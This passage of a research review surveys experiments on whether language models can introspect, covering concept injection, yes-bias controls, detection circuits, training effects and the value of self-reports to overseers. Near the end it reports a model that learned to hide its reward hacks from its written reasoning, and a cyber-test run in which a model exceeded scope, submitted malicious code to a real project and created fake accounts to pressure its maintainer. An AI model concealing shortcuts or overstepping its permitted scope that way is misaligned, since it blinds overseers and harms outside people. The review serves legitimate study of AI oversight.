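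This also casts doubt on controls that count how often a model says yes to unrelated questions, including Lindsey's. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies its odds by about 80. If the odds of "yes" to a factual question start at one in a million, the same multiplication brings them to 80 in a million, and the researcher sees no change. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no change on questions with obvious answers. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points, and with several prompts it rose more than on the question about injections.

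This argument has good replies, at least for larger models. Lederman and Mahowald measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", which avoids the problem of tiny starting values. When the model was asked about injected thoughts, an injection in the middle layers often multiplied this ratio by 10 to 1,000, even when the model then answered "no". On simple questions whose answer was obviously "no", injections lowered the ratio.

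Shrinking the gap toward zero also can't make "yes" more likely than "no", yet *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, reports a detection rate of 97% for the concept "trees" in Gemma 3 27B. The average of the 14 scores doesn't describe the individual models, which ranged from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. Sridharan calls the results mixed. In another test with reversed questions, such as "Was this a control trial?", injections pushed several models away from an obvious "yes", as the explanation predicts, but pushed others the opposite way.

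Tests that don't ask for a yes or no avoid much of the problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* asks the model to name the position where the researchers changed its hidden states, or to answer "none" if they changed nothing. Macar and colleagues also describe work by Godet, who first found that injections shifted Mistral 22B toward "yes" about equally on introspective and unrelated questions. Godet later found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

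Even in the largest models, some of the claimed detections probably come from a bias toward answering "yes". Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, an injection into Qwen made it say yes to this as often as to the question about itself, so they looked more closely at layers where the two rates differed. At one of these, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it gave either of these answers. A bias toward "yes" can therefore account for the small Llama's answers, but not for all of Qwen's.

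### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the trials in which a model claimed to detect an injected concept but named the wrong one. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong names, 75% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. "Apple" accounts for only 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles.

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, even when the researchers excluded guesses of "apple". "Apple" seems to be a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when told simply to name a word. If the models could detect the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should at least tend to be related to it, such as "boat" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting what it is. They attribute correct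 names to what Sridharan calls concept leakage.

They supported this with three further experiments:

- *Priming.* They replaced the model's "Ok" early in the conversation with the concept that they would inject, for example "Bread". Correct naming by Qwen rose by up to 18 points, and detection by at most 11. Without an injection, seeing the stray word never led either model to claim a detection.
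- *Stopping early.* When they ended the injection before the reply began, Qwen named the concept correctly much less often, while its detection rate depended far less on the continued injection.
- *Timing.* Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than correct ones, as though the vector needed time to win out over the default guess.

The priming result is the weakest of the three, because the visible word gives away the answer. The wrong guesses also can't show that the detector never reads content, since they are by definition the cases in which the content didn't come through. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence on the other side. They asked Qwen 32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine and computed the mutual information between the concept they injected, *X*, and the model's choice, *Y*:

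$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the injection and the model's choice is zero if the two are unrelated and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the model is always right. It was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the explanatory document, and 1.66 with the best prompt. With that prompt, the model almost always recognized "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread".

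Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't distinguish recognizing a concept from being more inclined to mention it. The vector was no longer active when the model chose from the list, but its traces in the cache could still favor one item. Sridharan's concept-mismatch test also casts doubt on whether models recognize the concept. The test injected either the concept named in the question or a different one, such as "masquerades" when the question asked about "oceans". None of the 14 models said yes significantly more often when the two matched. Sridharan takes this as evidence against introspection, but a model that could detect an injection without identifying its content would give the same result.

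In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a forum post about the Qwen work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that a model able to detect injected concepts can presumably also access its own naturally occurring activations. That inference is much weaker if the model detects only anomalies, because most of its activations are not anomalous. The experiments would then be weaker evidence about ordinary self-reports.

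### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, injecting 500 concepts in layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation down into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. The path they found runs as follows:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the layers just after the injection. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Each responds to certain directions, and more strongly the larger the injection. For "granite", some of them normally respond to geological terms, while others respond to interjections or informal transitions.
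2. The evidence carriers suppress a second set of features in layers 45 to 61, the gates. Without an injection, the gates are active and push the model toward "No".
3. Once the injection has suppressed the gates, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report a detection.

The main gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active when the researchers add a concept vector or its negative. This would explain why Lindsey's reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. It also fits the pattern of wrong guesses. Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, but they all act on a shared set of gates, and a suppressed gate carries little information about which concept suppressed it. The model names the concept mostly through other mechanisms in later layers.

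To test the path, the researchers set the gates back to their normal values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. No small group of evidence carriers was essential, since there are hundreds of thousands of them and each contributes little.

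These experiments rule out several trivial explanations, including that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If that were the explanation, swapping detected and undetected concepts' components along the direction that best separates the two groups should also swap their detection rates. For the detected concepts, this swap reduced detection from 66% to 39%, but swapping everything except that component reduced it almost as much, to 44%. The researchers also took the difference between two concept vectors and injected it in both directions. A single "yes" direction could explain detection in only one of the two, but the model detected both injections for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts.

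Removing the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference either, and the size of the vector did not explain which concepts the model detected. The model still reported injections, without false positives, under a prompt that set a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept, so the reports weren't just a way to bring up the concept.

The disturbance argument still applies in a modified form. Many of the gates are active in or just before negative answers in general, so suppressing them could weaken a "no" to other questions too. The circuit explains how an injection removes the "no", but it doesn't show that this happens only when the question is about injections. Lederman and Mahowald's comparisons between questions are still the better evidence on that point.

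### The training stage at which detection appears

Lindsey found no net success in pretrained Claude models. Macar and colleagues found the same in the pretrained version of Gemma, which reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. To find out which part of post-training makes the difference, they tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy of the model from each stage.

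After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen replies, OLMo still reported injections whether or not there had been one. The ability to detect them appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. False positives fell to about zero, while the model still reported some of the real injections.

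The researchers then retrained the supervised model in different ways, using 5,000 pairs of replies. The score is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference copy of the model | +12.8 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Imitating only the rejected replies | −16.2 |
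| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the contrast between a better and a worse reply. DPO produced a positive score even when the researchers applied it directly to the pretrained model, and the training data did not need to cover any particular subject. The effect is small, though. The released DPO version scored +9.8 and both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of injection trials.

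Nobody trained OLMo to detect injections, so the ability is a by-product. Preference training may teach a model to give a firm "no" when nothing is unusual, and an injection can then show up as a departure from that default. The main gate in Gemma fits this interpretation, because its response to injections is much weaker in the pretrained model. If so, DPO supplies part of the detector rather than only making the model willing to report what it had already noticed.

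### Trained denials

Assistants also learn in post-training to deny having thoughts or inner states, which could stop them from reporting injections they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. At a lower injection strength than in their main experiments, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the right concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. Fine-tuning models to prefer replies that affirmed having thoughts also raised detection. Adding a single vector trained on correct reports improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without false positives. The researchers think this vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what its existing circuit already detects.

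The weakening that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw in the last layers could have the same cause. Their explanatory document may work partly by making "yes" an acceptable answer. So a model's denial is poor evidence that it has detected nothing.

But trained denials also make the successes weaker evidence of introspection. Removing refusals from Gemma raised false positives from zero to 7.3%, so the habit of denial had been suppressing them. If a model habitually denied everything about its inner life and an injection sometimes broke that habit, it would claim detections only on injection trials, without monitoring its states. The same injections should also make it claim other things that assistants usually deny. Qwen did sometimes claim to have hands, though less often than it reported injected thoughts.

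In a December 2026 post for Eleos AI, Shiller examined how accurate reports relate to denials that come from a model's learned identity as an AI. He also tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He concludes that other explanations can account for much of the apparent access and generally undermine the case for introspection, though he thinks a definitive answer is out of reach.

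His conclusion rests partly on the assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who thought introspection more likely in advance could accept his results and be less skeptical. The best reply is that a general disturbance explains much of the evidence but not all of it. Qwen3-235B still claims to have injected thoughts more often than the control questions predict, at least at some layers, and the Gemma circuit has a specific structure that we wouldn't expect from a general disturbance. But these findings come from open models and don't show that Claude's claims reflect more than a disturbance.

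Some injected states produce almost no reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state that changed a model's behavior and could still be decoded at the point where its answer formed. After being trained to name the state, the model did so without error. Without that training, no method drew out more reports than matched controls, even when the model was asked while the state was present, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Trained denial might explain this, since assistants routinely disclaim feelings. Alternatively, the model may have lacked any path from the state to a report until it was trained to name the state.

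### Labels that an outsider can predict

Singh and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model could pass these tests without introspecting. Their two conditions for introspection are privileged access and second-order computation. Concept injection meets the privileged access condition by design, because the visible text is the same with and without an injection. They argue that experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations do not meet this condition.

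Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on short sentences describing actions, some of them unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. They labeled each sentence high or low based on how far its activations pointed in a chosen direction. In a new conversation, the model saw some sentences with their labels and had to predict the labels of others. It did well, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

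The chosen direction separated ethical from unethical actions, so a model could learn that one label goes with wrongdoing and continue the pattern without reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before computing the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it had no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

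Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions along which the activations vary most, chosen without reference to ethics. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' embeddings, which no layer of the network had yet processed. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

Singh and colleagues found the same in work by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), where a model has to predict how strongly it holds a belief when the prompt contradicts it, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of its original belief, on a three-level scale, with 48% accuracy. A classifier that was given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the false claim, reached 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

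If a classifier without access to the model's layers does as well as the model, the model's score is no evidence that it used such access. A defender of Ji-An and colleagues could fairly reply that the model may still have used it, since the classifiers show only how the task can be solved, and that a model might have access to some directions in its activations but not to arbitrary ones. Hahami and colleagues note that Ji-An's team had found better performance on directions that are easier to interpret and explain more of the variation, which suggested limited access.

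### Internal tampering or odd input

Concept injection avoids that problem, but in Lindsey's design "my activations were altered" is true on exactly the same trials as "my current state is unusual". Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, which they call gaslighting, where they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

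They first gave the models only Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. His result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, with very few false positives on ordinary trials. By that measure, Llama was much better than Claude. But both also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had only gaslighted them. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

The researchers then gave the models a third option, to report that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and leaned toward reporting an injection. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given two options, also failed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success is compatible with a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

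The two-option result may reflect the choices offered. Telling a model that it is obsessed with oceans does, loosely speaking, put a thought into its mind, and the model had no better option to choose. The three-option version rules out this explanation, but Qwen's failure there provides little evidence about whether it can tell the sources apart, because it mostly stopped reporting either of them.

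A stronger reply, which Singh and colleagues concede, is that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, much as people can notice a mood without knowing its cause. Confusing the two sources therefore doesn't rule out monitoring. But it does mean that a report of an "injected thought" can't be taken literally, which is consistent with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that their model accepted a false description of the intervention.

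The results also may not apply to every model. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude, and Lindsey's second experiment had shown that Opus 4.1 could name an injected concept and still copy the text correctly. That ability is related, but Lindsey didn't ask the model whether a researcher had manipulated its internal state or the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests a similar distinction in models that process images. The model has to name the main object in a picture, say whether the researchers injected a concept, and name that concept separately. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to distinguish the sources. They left out specially trained models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one that *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught to detect injections, because fine-tuning may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general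 capacity.

Passing the test with three options would not satisfy their second condition. A model could learn that injections leave one kind of trace and odd prompts another, and give the right answer for each without representing its own state *as* its own. The circuit in Gemma could work this way. Many weak signals add up, suppress the gates and remove the "no", and no step has to represent the fact that the model's activations are unusual.

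Singh and colleagues nevertheless cite the work of Macar and colleagues as a first step toward evidence of a monitoring process separate from the processing it monitors. A natural next experiment would be to run the gaslighting prompt on Gemma and record the gates. If the prompt suppressed them as an injection does, the circuit would be a general detector of odd states. If only injections suppressed them, the confusion between the prompt and an injection would have to arise later, when the model turns the signal into an answer.

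## Whether accuracy rises with size, release date and training

The OLMo checkpoints show that one stage of post-training can turn a model that reports injections indiscriminately into one that sometimes detects them. A newer model may therefore score higher because its developer changed the training recipe, not because it is newer, larger or more capable. No study so far has made the full comparison needed to tell these explanations apart.

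### What would establish a trend

A convincing comparison would meet five conditions:

- *One protocol.* Every model takes the same test with the same scoring. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to match Claude Opus 4.1 until small changes to the prompt lowered its score, so results from different prompts can't be lined up by date.
- *Several generations.* Any two models will differ in one direction or the other. If scores were random, three models would come out in rising order one time in six, and five models one time in 120.
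- *Comparable elicitation.* Each model needs the same chance to show what it can do. One that has learned to refuse questions about its inner states may fail a test that it could otherwise pass.
- *False positives counted.* A model that claims self-knowledge more readily will also be right more often.
- *A control for the self.* The gain has to exceed any gain on a matching task that isn't about the model itself.

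The last condition can be written as a difference between two differences:

$$G=(S_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{new}})-(S_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{old}})$$

*S* is a model's score on questions about itself, and *C* is a control score, such as another model's accuracy at predicting the same behavior. The model's advantage is *S* minus *C*, and *G* is the increase in that advantage from an older model to a newer one. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy and another model predicted it with 36.6%, an advantage of 12.8 points. GPT-3.5's advantage was 0.8 points, so *G* is 12.0 points. To show that the newer model knows itself better, *S* must rise as well, because a drop in *C* alone can make *G* positive.

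### Four comparisons

Four studies compare models of different size, release date or capability. Each study gives all its models the same test, so the table leaves out the first condition.

| Comparison | What varies | Result | Three or more generations | Comparable elicitation | False positives or guessing counted | Control for the self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Date and capability together | Advantage over an outsider of 0.8 points against 13 to 14 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
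| Lindsey: nine Claude models | Date, capability and post-training | Opus 4 and 4.1 lead, the other seven in no clear order | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Naphade and colleagues: Introspect-Bench | Date, size and developer | Gemini Flash 2.0, 2.5 and 3 average 61.5%, 62.4% and 62.6% | Yes | Partly | No | Not by generation |
| Blandfort and Pawar: small against frontier models | Size and capability | Frontier self-reports better by 0.02 (−0.12 to +0.17) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

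Lindsey used the same prompt for all the Claude models and reported each model's results at the layer and strength where it did best, but some older models tended to decline the exercise. He ran his controls for a bias toward answering "yes" only on Opus 4.1, so they can't show whether such a bias explains the differences between models.

Outside the Claude study, only Introspect-Bench tests three successive versions of one product, Gemini Flash. The average score rose with each version, but by a total of 1.1 points, and scores on individual tasks moved in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both its predecessor and its successor at predicting a particular word of its reply, but did worst of the three on the ethical dilemmas and on prompt reconstruction. OpenAI's small models improved more clearly, from 61.5% for GPT-4o Mini to 65.0% for GPT-4.1 Mini, although the newer model did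 worse on the Heads-Up word game.

Size doesn't predict the ranking either. Hermes 4 405B came last at 55.8%, 11 points behind Llama 3.3 70B. Naphade and colleagues also give no guessing baseline. Their printed reconstruction prompt offers three candidate questions, so chance would be 33%, not far below the Gemini models' 39% to 46%. And the paper's scores may not measure self-prediction at all, so the flat Gemini series is weak evidence either way.

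The comparison of small and frontier models is the best controlled. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts and settings on the small models, which might have put the frontier models at a disadvantage. To test the effect of tuning, they picked the best setting for each small model in hindsight. This raised the correlation between self-reports and behavior by only 0.07 on average, so tuning the settings for frontier models probably would not reveal a large advantage.

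Their figures also show why *G* alone can mislead. When models saw the exact test items, the frontier models without reasoning did no better than the small models on questions about themselves (+0.21 against +0.23) and worse on questions about AI agents in general (+0.17 against +0.30). The first score minus the second therefore rose from −0.06 for the small models to +0.04 for the frontier models, which looks like a gain in self-knowledge of 0.10. With reasoning turned on, the frontier models' scores rose to +0.33 on questions about themselves and +0.34 on questions about AI agents in general, and the apparent gain disappeared.

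### A comparison by size

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, isolated size better, using two families of open-weight models. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. Their paper repeats the earlier finding that an injection pushes Llama 8B toward "yes" equally on every question, with a correlation of 0.999. (An appendix treats the same correlation as proof that the "yes" answers are genuine. The main text has it right, because a model that detected injections would shift more on the question about them.)

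They therefore used the two tasks from *Detecting the Disturbance* in which a general tendency to say "yes" can't raise the score. In *sentence localization*, the model picks the sentence where the researchers injected a concept, and in *strength comparison*, it picks the stronger of two injections. They moved the injection through every position and swapped the two strengths, so a model that ignores the injection and always picks the same sentence scores exactly at chance.

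The researchers tried 1,000 concept vectors on each model, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract contrasts such as cooperation versus competition. They injected the vectors at every third layer and at six strengths.

At the best layer and strength, Llama 1B scored no better than chance (20%) on localization, Llama 3B about 65% and Llama 8B about 88%. The Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% on strength comparison with abstract concepts, where chance is 50%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the ability generally grows with size, though not at every step on every task.

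The same result in two families is better evidence than in one, but "size" doesn't mean the same thing for every model. The largest Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token, so its lead over the 4-billion-parameter Gemma can't come from much more computation per token.

The test is also narrower than Lindsey's, because every trial contains an injection and the researchers start the model's answer with a statement that it detects one. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model can tell if an injection happened, and false positives are impossible. The comparison also can't show an effect of release date, because the models in each family came out within a few months of each other.

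### What training adds

The researchers then trained the three Llama models on the localization task. Each example contained ten sentences with an injection at one of them, and the model learned to give the right number. They drew the injection layer at random and used 1,000 examples per pass, for up to three passes. Afterward they tested the models on 50 concepts that they had left out of training. These are the averages over all the layers and strengths they tested:

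| Model | Localization before | Localization after | Strength comparison before | Strength comparison after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Before training, average accuracy rises with model size, but even the 8B model is only 7 points above chance. It locates injections well at some layers and strengths but not at most others. After training on 2,000 examples, the smallest model beats the untrained 8B model by 44 points.

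Part of the reversal comes from the study's design. During training, the researchers injected only at layers 0 to 15, which are all of Llama 1B's layers but only 16 of the 28 and 32 layers in the larger models. They averaged accuracy over the full depth of each model. If the larger models scored at chance in every layer above 15, their averages in the trained layers would be about 51% and 44%. Both are still below the 1B model's 60.6%, so the untrained layers probably don't explain the whole reversal.

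The skill carried over to strength comparison less than Hahami and colleagues suggest. They highlight a version of the training in which Llama 1B also learned to name the concept, and its average on strength comparison rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But a model that ignored the injections would score 50%. The untrained model scored lower because it tended to pick the weaker injection, and training mostly removed this tendency. At the best layer and strength, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill transferred to some extent, but the result depends heavily on where and how strongly the researchers inject.

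Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised Llama 1B's localization only to 14.9%. The main version of the training reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 49.1% to 46.7% for the 1B model and from 69.6% to 67.7% for the 8B.

The researchers think that training brings out an ability the models already had. This is plausible for the 3B and 8B models, but Llama 1B reached only 15.4% at its best setting before training, so it had little ability to bring out. Training may have built a new mechanism for the task in that model. Either way, brief training mattered far more here than an eightfold difference in size.

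### Reasons to think self-knowledge is rising

The Claude results are the best evidence for a rise, because Opus 4 and 4.1 led in all three main experiments that required a report. A single chance quirk is unlikely to explain all three leads, since the best layer wasn't the same in each experiment. The models also could not have read about the experiments, because Lindsey published them after Anthropic had trained the models.

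Several unrelated tests suggest that larger or newer models know themselves better. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o had a large one. Among Qwen3 models given an adapter, the larger ones described their fine-tuned behaviors more accurately. In the tests where a model can delegate a question, frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of using their own uncertainty.

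A rise in accuracy would also make sense, because a model reporting on itself has to understand an unusual question, find the relevant information and put it into words. A more capable model should do each of these better, even if it has no more information about itself than its predecessor.

The main null result does not rule out a real improvement. The interval for the frontier models' advantage extends to +0.17, which would be a large gain given that self-reports barely correlate with behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also identify the weak association between exam accuracy and better self-reports as the one place where a larger sample might reveal a trend.

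### Reasons to doubt it

Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so the two are not independent evidence that newer models do better. If nine independent models were ranked at random, the two newest would take the top two places one time in 36. If the two Opus models are counted as one, the newest of the eight would come first by chance one time in eight. Further tests on the same models don't add independent models. The size of the Opus lead is some evidence beyond the ranking, but the other seven models showed no clear relation between capability and detection.

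Elicitation also affects results more than model generation does. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate by 53 points, while the whole range in the Claude study runs from near zero to about 20%. Prompts can also change how models rank. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the same explanatory document improved Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy and roughly halved Llama 3.3 70B's. A ranking from a single prompt may therefore reflect which models that prompt suits.

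Another problem is that models trained since late 2025 may have read about the tests. The document that helped the Qwen models included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, so a model trained on that abstract might benefit similarly. That would improve elicitation without improving the model's access to its own states. Familiarity could also distort tests of conduct. Blandfort and Pawar point out that public test items should make prediction easier, which makes their null result more convincing. But they can't tell whether frontier models misbehave so rarely because of their real tendencies or because they recognize the test.

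Better general skill can also look like better self-knowledge. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4 Pro's predictions about itself improved by 0.19, but its predictions about AI agents in general improved by 0.28. In most tests without that second measure as a control, the 0.19 would look like a substantial gain in self-knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5's scores on both measures fell slightly with reasoning on.

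The doubts weaken the case for a trend by release date more than the case for an effect of size. In two model families, larger models located injections better than smaller ones, with the same prompt and little difference in age. The evidence for release date is only the Opus lead and a gap between GPT-3.5 and its successors, and in both cases capability and training changed along with the date. The readings also partly concern different abilities, since a model could get better at noticing a change in its activations without knowing any more about how often it gives in to a user.

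### Later models

The obvious next step is to repeat Lindsey's tests on newer Claude models, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic has done so. The table of contents in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists no test of introspection or concept injection. The tests could still appear under another heading or in the card for a later model.

The card covers related subjects. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and used probes, which read information from activations, to look for representations of emotions. It also measured how often the model internally represented being tested but didn't say so. These methods could form part of a test of self-knowledge, since they produce both self-reports and measurements of internal states. Finding a trend would require comparing the two in the same way for several models.

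### Training that changes what a model discloses

Even a careful repeat would measure what models report, and training can change that without changing what they do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward through a shortcut) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

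Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 in its reasoning and left out 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, 80 mentioned and 46 not. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a modest drop in hacking, even though unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

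In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the written reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small and didn't feed into any production model, so the effect may differ in size in Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures are no evidence that the model knew less about its shortcuts at the end, but its score would still fall on a test that measured self-knowledge by how often a model admits to hacking. Such a test could equally overstate a newer model's self-knowledge. Models trained to confess factual errors also became more likely to confess hidden objectives, so a newer model could admit more about itself simply because its developer had rewarded admissions.

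## What an overseer can learn from a model's self-reports

A self-report can mislead an overseer (a person or system that checks a model's behavior) in two ways. The model may have accurate information about itself but report something else, as Google's model could have done with its shortcuts. Or it may report the best information it has, which may be wrong.

### Accuracy and honesty

| | The report matches the model's information | The report doesn't match it |
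|---|---|---|
| **The model's information about itself is accurate** | The report is true. | The model conceals something, such as a hidden objective that it could have described. |
| **The information is wrong or missing** | The model makes a sincere mistake, such as underestimating how often it gives in to users. | The report says little about the model, though it could be true by accident. |

A self-report alone often doesn't show whether a model is right about itself, mistaken, or dishonest. A model that denies having a hidden objective may have none, may be unable to detect the one it has, or may be hiding it. Mistakes and dishonesty need different remedies. Training a model to confess helps if it is hiding faults it knows about, but a model that doesn't know its faults may learn to confess to ones it doesn't have. Training a model on measurements of its own behavior gives it information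 about itself but doesn't train it to report that information honestly. Either problem could explain why models tend to predict better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a way to check reports without trusting them. They repeated the experiment with fictional characters' preferences on Qwen3-32B and saved the model at two points in its training. At the first, the model's choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated matched its choices only weakly (0.25). At the second, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

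The researchers then taught new characters to both versions, producing 32 pairs of models. They measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns were more alike in the models with accurate reports (average cosine similarity 0.34) than in those with inaccurate ones (0.08), which suggests that accurate reports draw on the same internal information as the choices. However, all the accurate models came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect how long each version had trained. The measure also probably can't detect lying, because a model could use the right information and then state the opposite.

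### How much a report or a silence is worth

Suppose a hidden state is present in 10% of cases. The model reports it 20% of the time when it is present, about the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts. It also reports the state 3% of the time when it is absent, roughly the highest rate compatible with no false positives in 100 trials. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the state *S* after a report *R*:

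$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R\mid S)\,P(S)+P(R\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}=\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.03\times 0.9}\approx 0.43$$

Of 1,000 cases, the state would be present in 100, and the model would report it in 20 of those. It would also make 27 false reports in the other 900 cases, so about 43% of its 47 reports would be true. The state would be present in 80 of the 953 cases with no report, or about 8%, compared with 10% of all cases. A report would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but the overseer would learn almost nothing from the lack of one.

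The result depends on how common the state is and how the model behaves:

| State present | Reported when present | Reported when absent | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 43% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.3% | 88% | 8% |
| 1% | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 42% | 20% | 19% | 7% |
| 10% | 91% | 3% | 77% | 1% |

Reducing false positives makes a report much more convincing evidence that a state is present, but hardly changes how much silence lowers the probability of that state. For silence to lower it from 10% to 1%, the model would have to report the state about 91% of the time when it is present. The fourth row uses Opus 4.1's rates when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. With that question, most reports would be false alarms.

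Results in real conditions are probably worse than those in the first row. The 20% rate comes from the layer and strength that worked best, and the prompt explained what to look for. An overseer can't choose the strength of a naturally occurring state and may not know what to ask about. If models mainly detect anomalies, they may also miss a harmful state that is normal for them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also questions whether better reports of injections would mean better reports of states such as deception, and recommends treating such reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings.

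Asking repeatedly would help only if the model missed different cases each time, so it would not reveal a state that the model can never detect or has learned to deny.

### A correct answer followed by an attack

An accurate, honest answer can still be a poor guide to a model's conduct if the overseer asks the wrong question. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In one run, the model attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs.

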